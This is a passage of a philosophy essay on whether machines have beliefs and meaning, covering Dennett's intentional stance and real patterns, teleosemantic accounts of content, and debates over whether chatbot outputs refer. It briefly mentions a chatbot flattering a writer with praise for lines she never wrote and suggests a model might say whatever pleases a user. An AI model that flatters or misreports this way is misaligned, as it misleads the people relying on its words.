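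From the *intentional stance*, we treat the program as a player who wants to win, knows the rules and thinks the queen should come out early. We therefore consider only the four queen moves, and we predict h5 because it is the only one that threatens to win a pawn. This prediction takes a few seconds, but it could be wrong even if every chip works, because the program may not be as rational as we assume.

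If we had assumed only that the program would play well, we would have expected a different move, such as a knight move. By ascribing a mistaken belief to the program, we can predict a bad move and still treat it as rational. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) says that with the intentional stance we can usually rule out only about ninety percent of the legal moves, which would leave three here. When the stances conflict, he trusts the physical stance over the design stance, and the design stance over the intentional stance, though the more reliable predictions take more work to make.

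He illustrates the difficulty with the Game of Life, which McCarthy had used for a similar purpose. A Life pattern that could work as a general-purpose computer, and so play chess, would need about ten trillion cells. With cells a millimeter wide, the screen would be about three kilometers across. One simple rule determines what every cell will do, but to predict a chess move that way we would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who knew how to read the pattern could instead predict the move by working out the best one for White.

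Allen Newell made a related proposal in 1982. He argued that computers have a "knowledge level" above the level at which they handle symbols. At the knowledge level, we describe only a computer's goals and what it knows, and we expect it to choose actions that it knows will serve those goals. Newell thought AI researchers already relied on such descriptions.

### When a pattern is real

The designer's remark is also much shorter than a record of the program's games. Dennett argues that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list. He bases this on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of a random series as one with no description shorter than the series itself. A pattern can be real even if nobody has found the shorter description.

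Suppose the program plays a hundred games, and we write 1 for each game in which its queen comes out early and 0 otherwise. The full list takes 100 bits. The queen comes out early in all but ten games. One observer, Jones, says that the queen always comes out early, and then lists the ten exceptions. Seven bits can identify any one of the hundred games, so the exceptions take 70 bits.

A second observer, Brown, notices that the program plays the same twenty opponents in turn, and that the last of them always blocks the center and keeps the queen in. Brown's rule is longer, but it leaves only five exceptions. If Jones's rule takes 10 bits to state and Brown's takes 45, the two descriptions compare like this:

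| | Jones | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The queen always comes out early | The queen comes out early except in every twentieth game |
| Length of the rule | 10 bits | 45 bits |
| Games the rule gets wrong | 10 | 5 |
| Length of the list of exceptions | 70 bits | 35 bits |
| Total | 80 bits | 80 bits |

Both totals are below 100, so both patterns are real. If Jones and Brown only want to bet on the next game, they can leave out the exceptions. Jones then has a very short rule that is wrong about once in ten games, and Brown has a longer one that is wrong about once in twenty. Brown can say that half of what Jones calls noise is part of the pattern, and Jones can answer that the simple rule is easier to use and still makes money. Dennett thinks neither has to be mistaken.

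The lengths of the two rules are invented, and they would change if we wrote the rules in a different code. With only a hundred games, the choice of code could determine which description is shorter, or even whether Brown's is shorter than the full list. The choice matters less when there is much more data.

Dennett's example is a set of pictures, each made of 900 dots. A program printed five black bars in each picture, with different amounts of random noise. He suggests describing a picture by stating the rule for the bars and listing the dots that break it, which saves space when only a few dots are wrong. In a picture with 25 percent noise, about 225 dots are wrong, and listing them at ten bits each would take 2,250 bits, more than the 900 bits needed for the whole picture. A better code, which exploits the fact that most dots are right, could reduce the picture to about 730 bits plus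 the rule. So the bars are still a real pattern, even though Dennett's way of listing exceptions saves no space here. If half the dots were wrong, the bars would be lost and no code would save space on average.

Dennett applies the same idea to people. Two observers of a woman called Ella might ascribe slightly different beliefs and desires to her and predict her behavior equally well over the years, each winning some bets that the other loses. They might even disagree about whether she will kill herself. He says there could be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

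When we can read a program's code, it is harder to accept that no evidence could favor one description of its beliefs and desires over another. One observer might say that our chess program thinks it should bring its queen out early, and another that it cares too much about attacking. If we read the code and find a scoring rule that rewards aggression, we have good reason to expect the second description to predict its moves better in unfamiliar positions. Dennett would say that we have switched to the design stance. We have, but what we learned there helped us choose between two descriptions from the intentional stance. Dennett needs a case in which no such evidence would ever favor either description, and he argues only that one could exist.

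The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if there are matching structures in the brain. In reply, Dennett produces more pictures of five bars by a different method. His program scatters dots more densely around five positions, then repeatedly recolors small groups of neighboring dots to match each group's majority color. This sharpens the edges until the result looks much like the first pictures, although no step draws a bar. "Five bars" is still a good short description of the result, just as "it brings its queen out early" is a good short description of a chess program that has no rule about queens.

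### Useful fiction or truth

Dennett compares beliefs to centers of gravity. A ring's center of gravity is in the hole, which is empty, yet engineers can use it to predict whether the ring will tip over. One of his critics called centers of gravity useful fictions, while Dretske called them real, and both meant this as an objection to Dennett. He replies that some abstract objects are useful because they help us describe real forces, while others are useless, such as the center of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he has ever lost.

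Astrology fails this standard. People have got rich by selling its patterns to others, but nobody has done so by betting on them. Scientists can also find patterns that aren't there. The Santa Fe Institute describes work by Tyler Millhouse, who proposes a criterion for how real a pattern is likely to be and mentions a study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain. A pattern is more convincing if it continues to predict data that wasn't used to find it.

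Dennett declined in 1991 to say whether his view was a kind of realism. But in 1981 he wrote that anything whose behavior the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", a line quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025). This wording suggests that he did not think of such beliefs as fictions.

The designer's remark tells us something true about how the program plays. This doesn't show that the program literally thinks, since a figure of speech can also convey a truth, as "the lawn is thirsty" does. Searle could accept that there is a pattern in the program's play, along with every prediction based on it, and still say that "thinks" is figurative here. To rule out that reading, Dennett needs the further claim that a person's beliefs are also nothing more than such a pattern. He points out that we predict people will duck from a thrown brick by ascribing beliefs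 to them, and that nobody could make the same prediction by tracing light and nerve signals. This explains why we ascribe beliefs to people, but it doesn't show that having a belief involves nothing more than fitting such a pattern.

### A stone and a table of moves

Dennett's view doesn't imply that a falling stone has a mind, as Searle worried it would. Saying what the stone "wants" adds nothing to the law of falling bodies, whereas saying what a good chess program wants helps us a great deal in predicting its moves.

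Searle could reply that how much we gain from the intentional stance depends on who is predicting, since someone who could instantly calculate every voltage would have no use for it. Dennett's definition partly answers this by making patterns independent of observers, because the shorter description exists whether or not anyone needs it. But which pattern an observer should use still depends on the observer's time and interests, as when Dennett lets Jones and Brown choose between an easy rule and an accurate one.

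Ned Block raised a different problem in 1981 by imagining a machine that could hold a sensible conversation for an hour by looking up each reply in an enormous table. The programmers would have worked out in advance what to say at every point in every possible conversation. Block argued that the only intelligence involved would be the programmers'.

We could do the same for chess with a table that lists a good move for every position. The machine would look up the current position and play the listed move, without comparing moves or working anything out. We could still predict its play from the intentional stance just as well as we predict the play of a program that compares moves. We also couldn't dismiss the table as we dismissed Putnam's rock, because it would give a good move even for positions that never came up.

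Nobody could build such a machine, because chess has more than 10^40 possible positions and a table of conversations would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real machine that plays well in countless new positions must therefore be using some general method. But Block's example only has to be conceivable to show that behaving well is different from having the right internal workings.

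Dennett's defenders could say that somebody had to work out the moves in the table, so the pattern in the machine's play records their thinking, as a recording preserves a violinist's playing. This is plausible, but it concedes Block's point by making belief depend on how the moves come about, while Dennett's line about believers mentions only how well we can predict them. Block's objection therefore succeeds against the view that predictability is all there is to belief, but not against the weaker view that successful prediction is good evidence of belief in any machine people could actually build.

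### What language models add

Language models train on so much text that some people suspect they are a kind of lookup table. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, respond partly by citing an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who trained a small network to do clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2. At first the network got every sum in its training data right but did badly on new ones, as a lookup table would. With much more training, it learned a general method and then lost its stored answers. This shows that a network can go beyond memorizing, but not that a particular chatbot has done so on a particular subject.

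Philosophers disagree about how much understanding to attribute to machines. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend what they call the "Whole Hog Thesis". In a passage that *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* quotes, they describe ChatGPT as "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans". Goldstein and Levinstein say that Cappelen and Dever argue directly from what chatbots can do, such as answering questions and making suggestions. SAM answered questions too, so the argument must depend on the range and quality of the answers.

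Goldstein and Levinstein instead ask whether chatbots meet the conditions in existing theories of belief. On Dennett's theory, the best evidence of belief comes from agents that write software. These agents break a goal into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails, and it is natural to explain this by what they want and what they believe about the code. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set the agents' goals, and that agents may start each session with no memory of the last. The first objection seems weak, since employees also get many of their goals from other people.

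Goldstein and Levinstein take instability more seriously, because it is hard to say what a model believes if a small change in the wording of a question leads to a very different answer. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to achieve it. Almost any answer could be an attempt to please someone, so the second suggestion doesn't shorten the description of the model's behavior unless we can use it to predict which answers the model will give. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence doesn't settle whether language models have beliefs and desires.

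Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test for this kind of stability. In one experiment, they gave models the details of 500 patients and asked sixteen questions about each. Some questions asked how likely the patient was to have chronic kidney disease. Others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient, and presented the same choice in different ways. For example, they might ask a model to act if the probability was above 33 percent, to decide given that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or to choose whether to take an equivalent bet.

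Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to infer one number between 0 and 1 for each patient, which they treated as the model's degree of belief. They then used this number to predict the model's other answers. A single number can encode anything if the decoding rule is complicated enough, so they required the chance of a "yes" to rise steadily with the degree of belief. They did the same with players' hidden roles in the game Werewolf and with the results of social science experiments.

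For the strongest models, the predictions put two cases in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. Using two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the strongest models, the method also worked on a subject or a way of presenting the choice that the researchers had left out when fitting it.

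This is close to what Dennett asked for, since one number summarizes much of the information in sixteen answers, with some noise. It also weakens the objection from instability, at least for capable models and yes-or-no questions. But a simple medical calculator that turned a patient's age and blood pressure into a risk score and compared it with a threshold would pass the same test. We could write down the calculator's formula and wouldn't need to mention belief. Nobody has a comparably short formula for a language model, so describing it in terms of beliefs is more useful.

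Other arguments against ascribing beliefs to chatbots start from their mistakes, or from how they work. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply to both. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. The paper compares this with people who say that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the Ark, forgetting that it was Noah. An isolated mistake like this doesn't show that a person can't reason, so it doesn't show that about a model either.

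They also reject the argument that a model is "just" multiplying matrices or predicting the next token. We can explain human behavior by neurons without denying that people have beliefs, and "it predicts the next token" fits any answer the model might give, so we can't use it to work out which answer to expect. This is a good reply to such a general claim, but a more specific alternative to understanding can predict the model's answers better. For example, we would expect the mistake about the surgeon from a model that had memorized the riddle, but not from one that understood it.

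Some critics object to the intentional stance itself. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that if having a mental state is just a matter of being interpretable in mental terms, we will ascribe too many mental states to AI. *AI and World Models* (2026) treats the stance as an instinct to see a mind in anything that can converse, and warns that it misleads people about chatbots. That is a fair warning about users, who rarely test their impressions against new predictions, but it is a weaker objection to Dennett, whose standard requires such tests.

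Two recent proposals try to keep the useful part of the stance while claiming less. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers ascribes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to the systems we talk to. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines quasi-belief the way Dennett's kind of theory defines belief, but offers the definition only for a new term. Researchers can then say that a model quasi-believes something without deciding whether it really believes it, much as McCarthy used "weak mental qualities" to talk about thermostats.

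Grzankowski and colleagues propose a different minimal kind of belief, based on Fodor's theory. It requires an internal state that has the right content and plays the right part in causing behavior. They think that language models may have such states, and that these would be genuinely mental even if human beliefs involve more. Dennett's chess program quasi-believes that it should get its queen out early, because that description predicts its play, but it lacks the Fodorian belief because none of its internal states has that content.

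## A vending machine moved from the United States to Panama

To apply Fodor's standard for belief to a machine, we need to know what gives an internal state its content. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, approaches this question through the example of a soft-drink machine built in the United States. The machine contains a device that accepts quarters and rejects other objects. Dennett calls it a two-bitser, after "two bits", slang for a quarter. When a customer puts in a quarter, the device goes into a physical state, Q, and the machine releases a drink. The device sometimes also goes into Q when someone puts in a slug, a worthless metal disc of about the right size and weight, and we say it has made a mistake.

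Now suppose someone installs the device in a soft-drink machine in Panama. The Panamanian quarter-balboa looks different from a US quarter, but it has the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal, so it also puts the device into Q. (Panama accepts US coins in real life, so we have to imagine an owner who doesn't.) In the United States, a quarter-balboa is a kind of slug, so accepting one is a mistake. In Panama, although nothing inside the device has changed, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake.

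Listing the causes of the machine's state Q doesn't tell us what Q means. If a state meant whatever caused it, Q would mean "a quarter, a quarter-balboa or a good slug", and the machine could never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives a human example. Joan sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. If her thought meant whatever caused it, it would mean "a cat or a small fox", and she would be right. Dretske thought that any account of meaning must allow for error. In a passage quoted in Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content*, he says that only a system that can get things wrong has "something approximating meaning" when it gets them right.

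### Designers, owners and history

Dennett says that only the shared intentions of the device's designers, builders, owners and users make it a quarter detector and not a slug detector. But these people may not share an intention. The American designers wanted it to detect US quarters. If their intention decided the matter, the device would make a mistake every time it accepted a quarter-balboa in Panama, even though its owner there would see nothing to repair.

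Defining Q's meaning by the machine's present use gives a better answer in Panama, but then we have to decide whose use counts. Children who have discovered that the machine accepts washers are using it too, but their use doesn't make Q mean "washer". A machine forgotten in a basement has no present use, yet its Q state could still misrepresent a slug as a quarter.

Q's meaning might instead depend on why the machine is there. The Panamanian owner installed it because such machines accept quarter-balboas, and nobody installed it because it accepts washers. This remains true when people forget the machine. The approach also gives a sensible answer if a shipping clerk sends the machine to Panama by mistake. Q is still about US quarters at first. If the new owner notices that the machine is earning money and keeps it for that reason, Q comes to be about quarter-balboas, though perhaps not at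 any exact moment. Preston similarly holds that a past assignment determines what a computer computes, but on this account a later decision to keep the machine can also determine what Q means.

The relevant history still depends on what people wanted, so Q has only derived meaning. According to the functional-history account, which philosophers call teleosemantics, a history without any people in it can also give a state its meaning. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) traces the idea to work that he, Ruth Millikan, Fodor and Dretske published from 1984 onward.

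### Mistakes that nobody has to notice

Dretske starts from what he calls indication. A state indicates a condition only if, in the right background circumstances, the condition always holds when the state occurs. A state therefore can't indicate a condition that doesn't hold. But it can have the *function* of indicating something and fail to indicate it, as a heart can fail to pump. Dretske says a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating.

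Feser (2010) explains this with Dretske's example of a doorbell. The ringing means that someone has pressed the button, even when a faulty bell rings by itself, because people gave the bell the function of indicating this. Dretske's other example is a kind of marine bacteria, which nobody gave a function. Tiny magnets inside the bacteria point them toward magnetic north, which in the northern hemisphere also leads them down into mud without oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet in the wrong place, the bacteria swim up and die. They seem to have made a mistake, and it would be one even if the person holding the magnet had no concept of meaning.

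Millikan's version begins with a definition of function from *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989). Roughly, a thing has the function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F and exists partly because they did F. A product can also inherit a function from whatever produced it.

She then treats every representation as a message from a producer to a consumer. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive. Diving at such splashes helped their ancestors survive because there was often danger at that place and time, so the splash means "danger here, now". If there is no danger, the splash is false and the other beavers waste energy. The splash only has to have coincided with danger often enough for diving to be worthwhile, whereas Dretske's strict definition of indication would require it to be reliable.

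A producer and a consumer can also be parts of one animal. A frog's visual system sends a signal when something small, dark and moving passes, and another mechanism shoots out the tongue. Frogs have this mechanism because it fed their ancestors when the signal coincided with food. So on Millikan's account the signal means "frog food here, now", and a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake whether or not anyone is observing it.

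### Food, or something small and dark

Dretske saw a difficulty with his own example. We can describe the magnets' function as indicating water without oxygen or, equally well, as indicating the direction of the local magnetic field. If their function is to indicate the field's direction, the bacteria that follow the bar magnet make no mistake, because their magnets indicate that direction correctly. Evolution favored the magnets for doing both, since the bacteria find the mud by following the field.

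Giving the bacteria another sense wouldn't help, because if they could also detect dim light, their state might mean "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske's solution was to require learning. If an animal can keep learning new signs of the same thing, there is no fixed list of signs for its state to represent. In Stich's summary, conditioning gives a state control over a movement because of what the state already indicates, and the state thus acquires the function of indicating it. But if error required learning, an animal's inborn senses could never misrepresent anything, and Dretske later seems to have dropped the general requirement.

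The frog raises a similar problem. Another philosopher, Karen Neander, argues that evolution could select the frog's visual system only for responding to things it can detect. It can't detect nutrition, so on her account the signal means "something small, dark and moving". The two accounts agree about some mistakes but not others:

| What the frog snaps at | Millikan: "frog food" | Neander: "small, dark and moving" |
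|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct |
| A small, dark lead pellet rolling past | Mistake | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand, after damage to the frog's brain | Mistake | Mistake |

Neander's answer fits scientific explanations of vision, in which the brain registers visible features first. But it implies that a frog could starve while snapping at pellets without ever misperceiving anything.

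Millikan's answer has odd results too, as Paul Pietroski showed with imaginary animals called kimu. A mutation gives them a state that responds to red, which they enjoy, so every morning they climb a hill to look at red things. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's account, the state means "no snorf here" and has nothing to do with red. Yet the kimu would walk over to a red flag planted among the snorf. Millikan accepts the result. She asks how else a tortoise could think "chow this way", given that it can't see whether something is nutritious.

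Philosophers have proposed several compromises, including "fly" and "small, dark, moving food". *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* says that after thirty years nobody has answered the objection satisfactorily. But on all of these accounts, the signal doesn't mean "hawk" and snapping at the hand is a mistake. With the logic gate that computes AND or OR, by contrast, we could swap the labels without changing which cases count as errors.

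The coin detector's state, Q, is as ambiguous as the frog's. The detector responds only to physical properties such as weight and size, so we could say that Q means "a disc of this kind". Its meaning then doesn't change in Panama, and neither coin ever causes a mistake. Or we could say that Q has always meant "a coin worth a quarter *here*". Its meaning still doesn't change in Panama, but different coins make it true, just as "today" will refer to a different day tomorrow. Dennett's description, in which Q stops being about US quarters, is one of at least three that fit the story.

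### The robot and the selfish gene

Dennett thinks that when the evidence supports more than one answer about what something is for, no further fact makes one of them right, and so no fact settles what its states mean. He applies the same rules to people. Suppose a tribe uses the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, another gas made of carbon and hydrogen, and they call it "glug" too. Dennett doubts that there is any fact about whether they have made a mistake, since nothing they had said or done before then favored "methane" over "gas of this general kind" as the meaning of "glug".

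Dennett also imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect their hibernating body until then. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. Searle would say that its states have at most derived meaning, because a person built it for a purpose. Dennett answers that we are in the same position, because we are, in Richard Dawkins's image, survival machines that natural selection built to preserve our genes. If the robot's meaning is derived from its builder, ours is derived from natural selection, and nothing has intrinsic intentionality in Searle's sense.

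The argument uses "derived" in two senses. A French sentence gets its meaning from speakers whose thoughts are already about something. Genes have no thoughts to pass on, as Dennett recognizes when he calls them "Unmeant Meaners". If the history of our genes gives our thoughts meaning, it does so without anyone interpreting those thoughts, and Searle used "intrinsic" for meaning that doesn't depend on interpretation. So the functional-history account may explain how intrinsic intentionality arose. Dennett can resist this only if natural functions also depend on interpretation.

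In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan writes that "Indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history." We may never find out what evolution selected some organ for, but there can still be an answer. She accepts that functions can be vague or ambiguous in places, but denies that this makes all meaning a matter of interpretation. She also thinks that predicting behavior from beliefs and desires depends on facts about design. Suppose we can see only a corner of a sheet of paper, and its ink marks match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of Stockholm only if we thought somebody had drawn a map. Similarly, a few sensible actions give us reason to expect more only if we think something designed the agent to act sensibly.

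Her distinction between evidence and history is sound, but it doesn't help with the frog. We could know everything that happened to every ancestral frog and still have to choose between "food" and "small, dark and moving". Dennett may be right that neither this question nor the one about "glug" has an answer. But the tribe's word plainly isn't about the moon, so these examples give no reason to think human meaning is generally open to interpretation.

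### What hearts are for

Searle rejects the account at its starting point, because he thinks that people assign all functions, including the heart's. He accepts the usual objection's premise that hearts pumped blood long before anyone could observe them. He also accepts that, as Preston says, whether a heart pumps has nothing to do with how anyone treats it. He even says that hearts go on functioning when nobody is paying attention, whereas bathtubs need people to use them as bathtubs. He denies only that pumping is their *function* regardless of what we value.

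A dinosaur with a damaged heart valve is a better objection. Something seems to have gone wrong with its heart, although nobody existed who could have valued its survival. Searle would say that we are now judging the heart by our own values. But Millikan can describe the failure without the word "wrong". Even before there were any people, it was true that the valve failed to do what earlier valves had done, and that dinosaurs had valves because the earlier ones did it.

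Searle has three objections to defining functions by their history, as Millikan does. First, the heart would still have the function of pumping blood if Darwin's theory turned out to be false. Second, the definition would make spreading germs the function of colds, since colds exist because they spread germs. Third, it doesn't explain why we call some hearts better than others.

The first two objections concern the ordinary word "function", but Millikan says she is introducing a technical term. Searle accepts that "no one could object" to this, and a theory of meaning can use technical terms. The complaint about better and worse hearts matters more, because false beliefs also seem defective. Defenders of the account answer that they need only a standard that separates correct states from incorrect ones, not a claim about what anybody ought to do. The dinosaur's valve shows that history can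 supply such a standard, but not that being false consists only in failing to meet it.

The account is also much harder to accept for people than for vending machines. Suppose a freak collision of particles in a swamp produced an exact copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson. This Swampman would talk just like Davidson, but he would have no evolutionary history and would never have learned anything. On the standard versions of the account, he would therefore have no beliefs or desires. Yet if Davidson was thirsty when the copy formed, Swampman would presumably feel thirsty too, and for Searle that feeling is already about drinking.

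Millikan and Neander reply that our intuition about Swampman is mistaken, just as people in 1700 would have been mistaken to think that water could be something other than H2O. Papineau says that his theory is about the actual world, which contains no Swampmen. Dennett, in a passage that Millikan quotes, compares the question to asking physicists what they would call an object that attracted iron without a magnet's internal structure, when they would have more important things to worry about than its name.

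None of this counts against a coin detector that a factory copies from an earlier model. The factory uses the same design partly because the earlier detectors worked, so the copy has a history.

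## Sentences printed by a chatbot

Words also have histories. People have passed on the name of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano (1858–1932) since his lifetime, in letters, lectures and textbooks. Suppose a language model trained on some of those textbooks prints "Peano was Italian", and nobody has read it yet. Does the sentence already mean something, or does it need a reader?

When a chatbot prints a sentence containing the name "Peano", the sentence has a meaning in English, and it would have one if nobody had ever built a computer. That leaves open whether the printed words refer to Peano and whether the model means anything by them. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) describes ants whose tracks in the sand accidentally spell out an English sentence about Peano. The sentence has a meaning in English, but the tracks aren't about anybody. If a logic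 student called Luke texts the same words to a friend, they are about Peano, and Luke means something by them. The words on a photocopy of Luke's message still refer to Peano, although the photocopier means nothing by them.

### The octopus and the likely words

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller described two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes so good at predicting the replies that one day it cuts the cable and takes one islander's place. Small talk goes well. Then the other islander, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon from sticks, and the octopus can't help. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* explains, the imitation fails when a good reply depends on circumstances the octopus can't observe.

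Bender and Koller used "form" to mean the marks, sounds or bytes of a language. They used "meaning" for the relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. They concluded that a system that learns only from form can't learn meaning, even in principle.

The octopus story contains both a prediction and a principle. The prediction now looks wrong, because chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. They can do so because people have written a great deal about both, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. The principle still holds, since even an octopus with a whole library would never have encountered a bear. But the principle concerns what the octopus can *learn*, and Mandelkern and Linzen point out that whether its words refer to anything is a separate question.

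*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) proposes that people keep reminding themselves what a language model does. If we type "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model prints "Neil Armstrong", he says, we have really asked which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of published text. The model completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" by the same kind of calculation, even though the first answer depends on an event on the Moon and the second only on a nursery rhyme.

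Calling "Neil Armstrong" the likely continuation describes the calculation well, but it doesn't show that the answer isn't also about the Moon. That continuation is likely because Armstrong walked there first and people wrote about it. If Buzz Aldrin had gone down the ladder first, the same training would have led to a different answer.

Shanahan was mainly interested in what the model itself could mean or believe, and took no stand on whether the printed words have meaning. In his example, Bob tells Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and a simple question-answering program prints the same sentence. Bob has some idea of what Alice wants to know and intends to tell her, but according to Shanahan, the program has no such intention and doesn't know that a person is asking. He also thought it made no sense to ascribe beliefs to the bare model, though the whole system that developers build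 around it might have some if it could check its words against the world.

In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that he had been giving advice about how to use words, not a theory of what models really are. He thinks the word "belief" fits best in situations such as when somebody asks whether a pot is full, and another person walks over, looks in and reports back. A text-only chatbot can't do this. But he writes that as developers add images, tools and robot bodies, we need less caution in using such words.

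Developers have since added all of these to some systems. A chatbot that prints "Peano was Italian" may have just looked him up on the web, and if we send it a photograph of the pot, it can report whether the pot is full. Shanahan warned in 2022 that a system might print "This is a picture of a dog" only because the picture contained a kennel. This worry is reasonable, and we can test for the error by showing the system an empty kennel.

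Developers now adjust models using people's ratings of their answers. Shanahan thought this altered his account only slightly. In his view, the model then computes which words are likely and would also please the raters. But developers also reward models for results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests, and "likely words" is a poor description of what this kind of training favors.

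There is also some evidence that models represent what their users want. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) studied six language models using probes, small models that detect a chosen property in a network's internal activity. The probes could distinguish users who wanted recognition for something they shared from users who wanted it evaluated, although three of the six language models didn't act on this distinction by default. But a system can represent someone else's intention without having one of its own.

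### An argument that the words mean nothing

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that even a model's words are meaningless, because the model lacks intentions. Their two premises are that a string of words has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and beliefs, and that language models can't have them. If both are true, the printed "Peano was Italian" is no more about Peano than the ants' tracks are.

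To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that a woman called Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks the thing she has seen there is the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it differently.

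Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," either woman could be wearing the glasses, and the glasses could belong to either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if a model printed this, there would be no fact about which woman each pronoun referred to.

"Peano was Italian" isn't ambiguous in this way, so they also need a more general argument. Any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English, but in British English it may be about a car. They say the speaker's intention determines which kind of English she is speaking, and that a string nobody intends in any language has no meaning.

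The bat example shows that a speaker's intention can override what listeners assume, but it leaves open whether something else can settle the meaning when there is no intention. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, mentions a proposal that intentions, when present, may help determine what a word like "that" refers to but aren't necessary. If somebody asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it prints that a bat is a mammal and can fly, the rest of the conversation seems to settle what "bat" means. The sentence about the glasses may have no definite meaning if a model prints it, but that doesn't mean every sentence a model prints lacks one.

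Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that chatbots are useful because readers give their text an "ersatz" meaning. We pretend that a competent English speaker wrote it, and choose the reading from which we are likely to learn most. But suppose a chatbot prints "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Kurt Gödel proved this, so we would learn more by taking "Peano" to stand for Gödel. Instead, we say that the sentence is false. To explain why, Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to suppose that our imaginary writer uses "Peano" as other English speakers do, and then the history of the name determines the reading even within the pretense.

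Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić defend the opposite conclusion in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They discuss the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It printed admiring comments about lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić argue that people who complain about such "hallucinations" already assume that the text is meaningful, since otherwise it couldn't be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the complaint is part of the pretense, so the example doesn't refute them, but it is simpler to say that ChatGPT's sentences were false.

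### Whether a model could have the right intentions

For the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow a speaker's intention to be implicit. They don't require speakers to think about the conventions of English, which small children can't do. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and her intention consists in one of these concepts explaining why she spoke. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that a model has nothing comparable.

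A chatbot's software cuts text into tokens, which often aren't meaningful units, and gives each token a vector, or list of numbers. One argument is that "bat" has the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, so the vector can't determine which kind a sentence refers to.

This is true only at the start of the calculation. Grindrod describes how each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, replaces a word's vector with a weighted sum of the vectors in the surrounding text, using weights that depend on how well the words match in ways the network has learned. Suppose that vectors had only two numbers, and that "bat" started as (1, 1), "cave" as (2, 0) and "wicket" as (0, 2). If the new vector for "bat" came half from itself and half from its neighbor, it would be (1.5, 0.5) after "cave" and (0.5, 1.5) after "wicket". Real vectors have thousands of numbers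 and pass through many layers. The later vectors might still not amount to two concepts, but an argument about the starting vector can't show that.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that the same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and they say it has no way of knowing which it is processing. But nerve signals from the eye and the ear are also much alike, and nobody concludes that a brain can't represent sounds. The objection that developers train models only to predict tokens is also weak, because natural selection favored only survival and reproduction and still produced animals that can recognize faces.

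By their own definition, whether a model has an implicit intention depends on which internal states explain its output. Researchers can investigate this by experiment, and the way developers build and train models doesn't rule out such an intention in advance.

### Borrowing a name

Mandelkern and Linzen think that a word can refer to something even if the speaker knows almost nothing about it. In their story, Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." His only real belief about Peano is false, because Gödel proved this. Yet when Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. The name still refers to Peano when Luke uses it because he got it from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano.

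This view of names comes from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Putnam noted that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", they are wrong, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when they use it.

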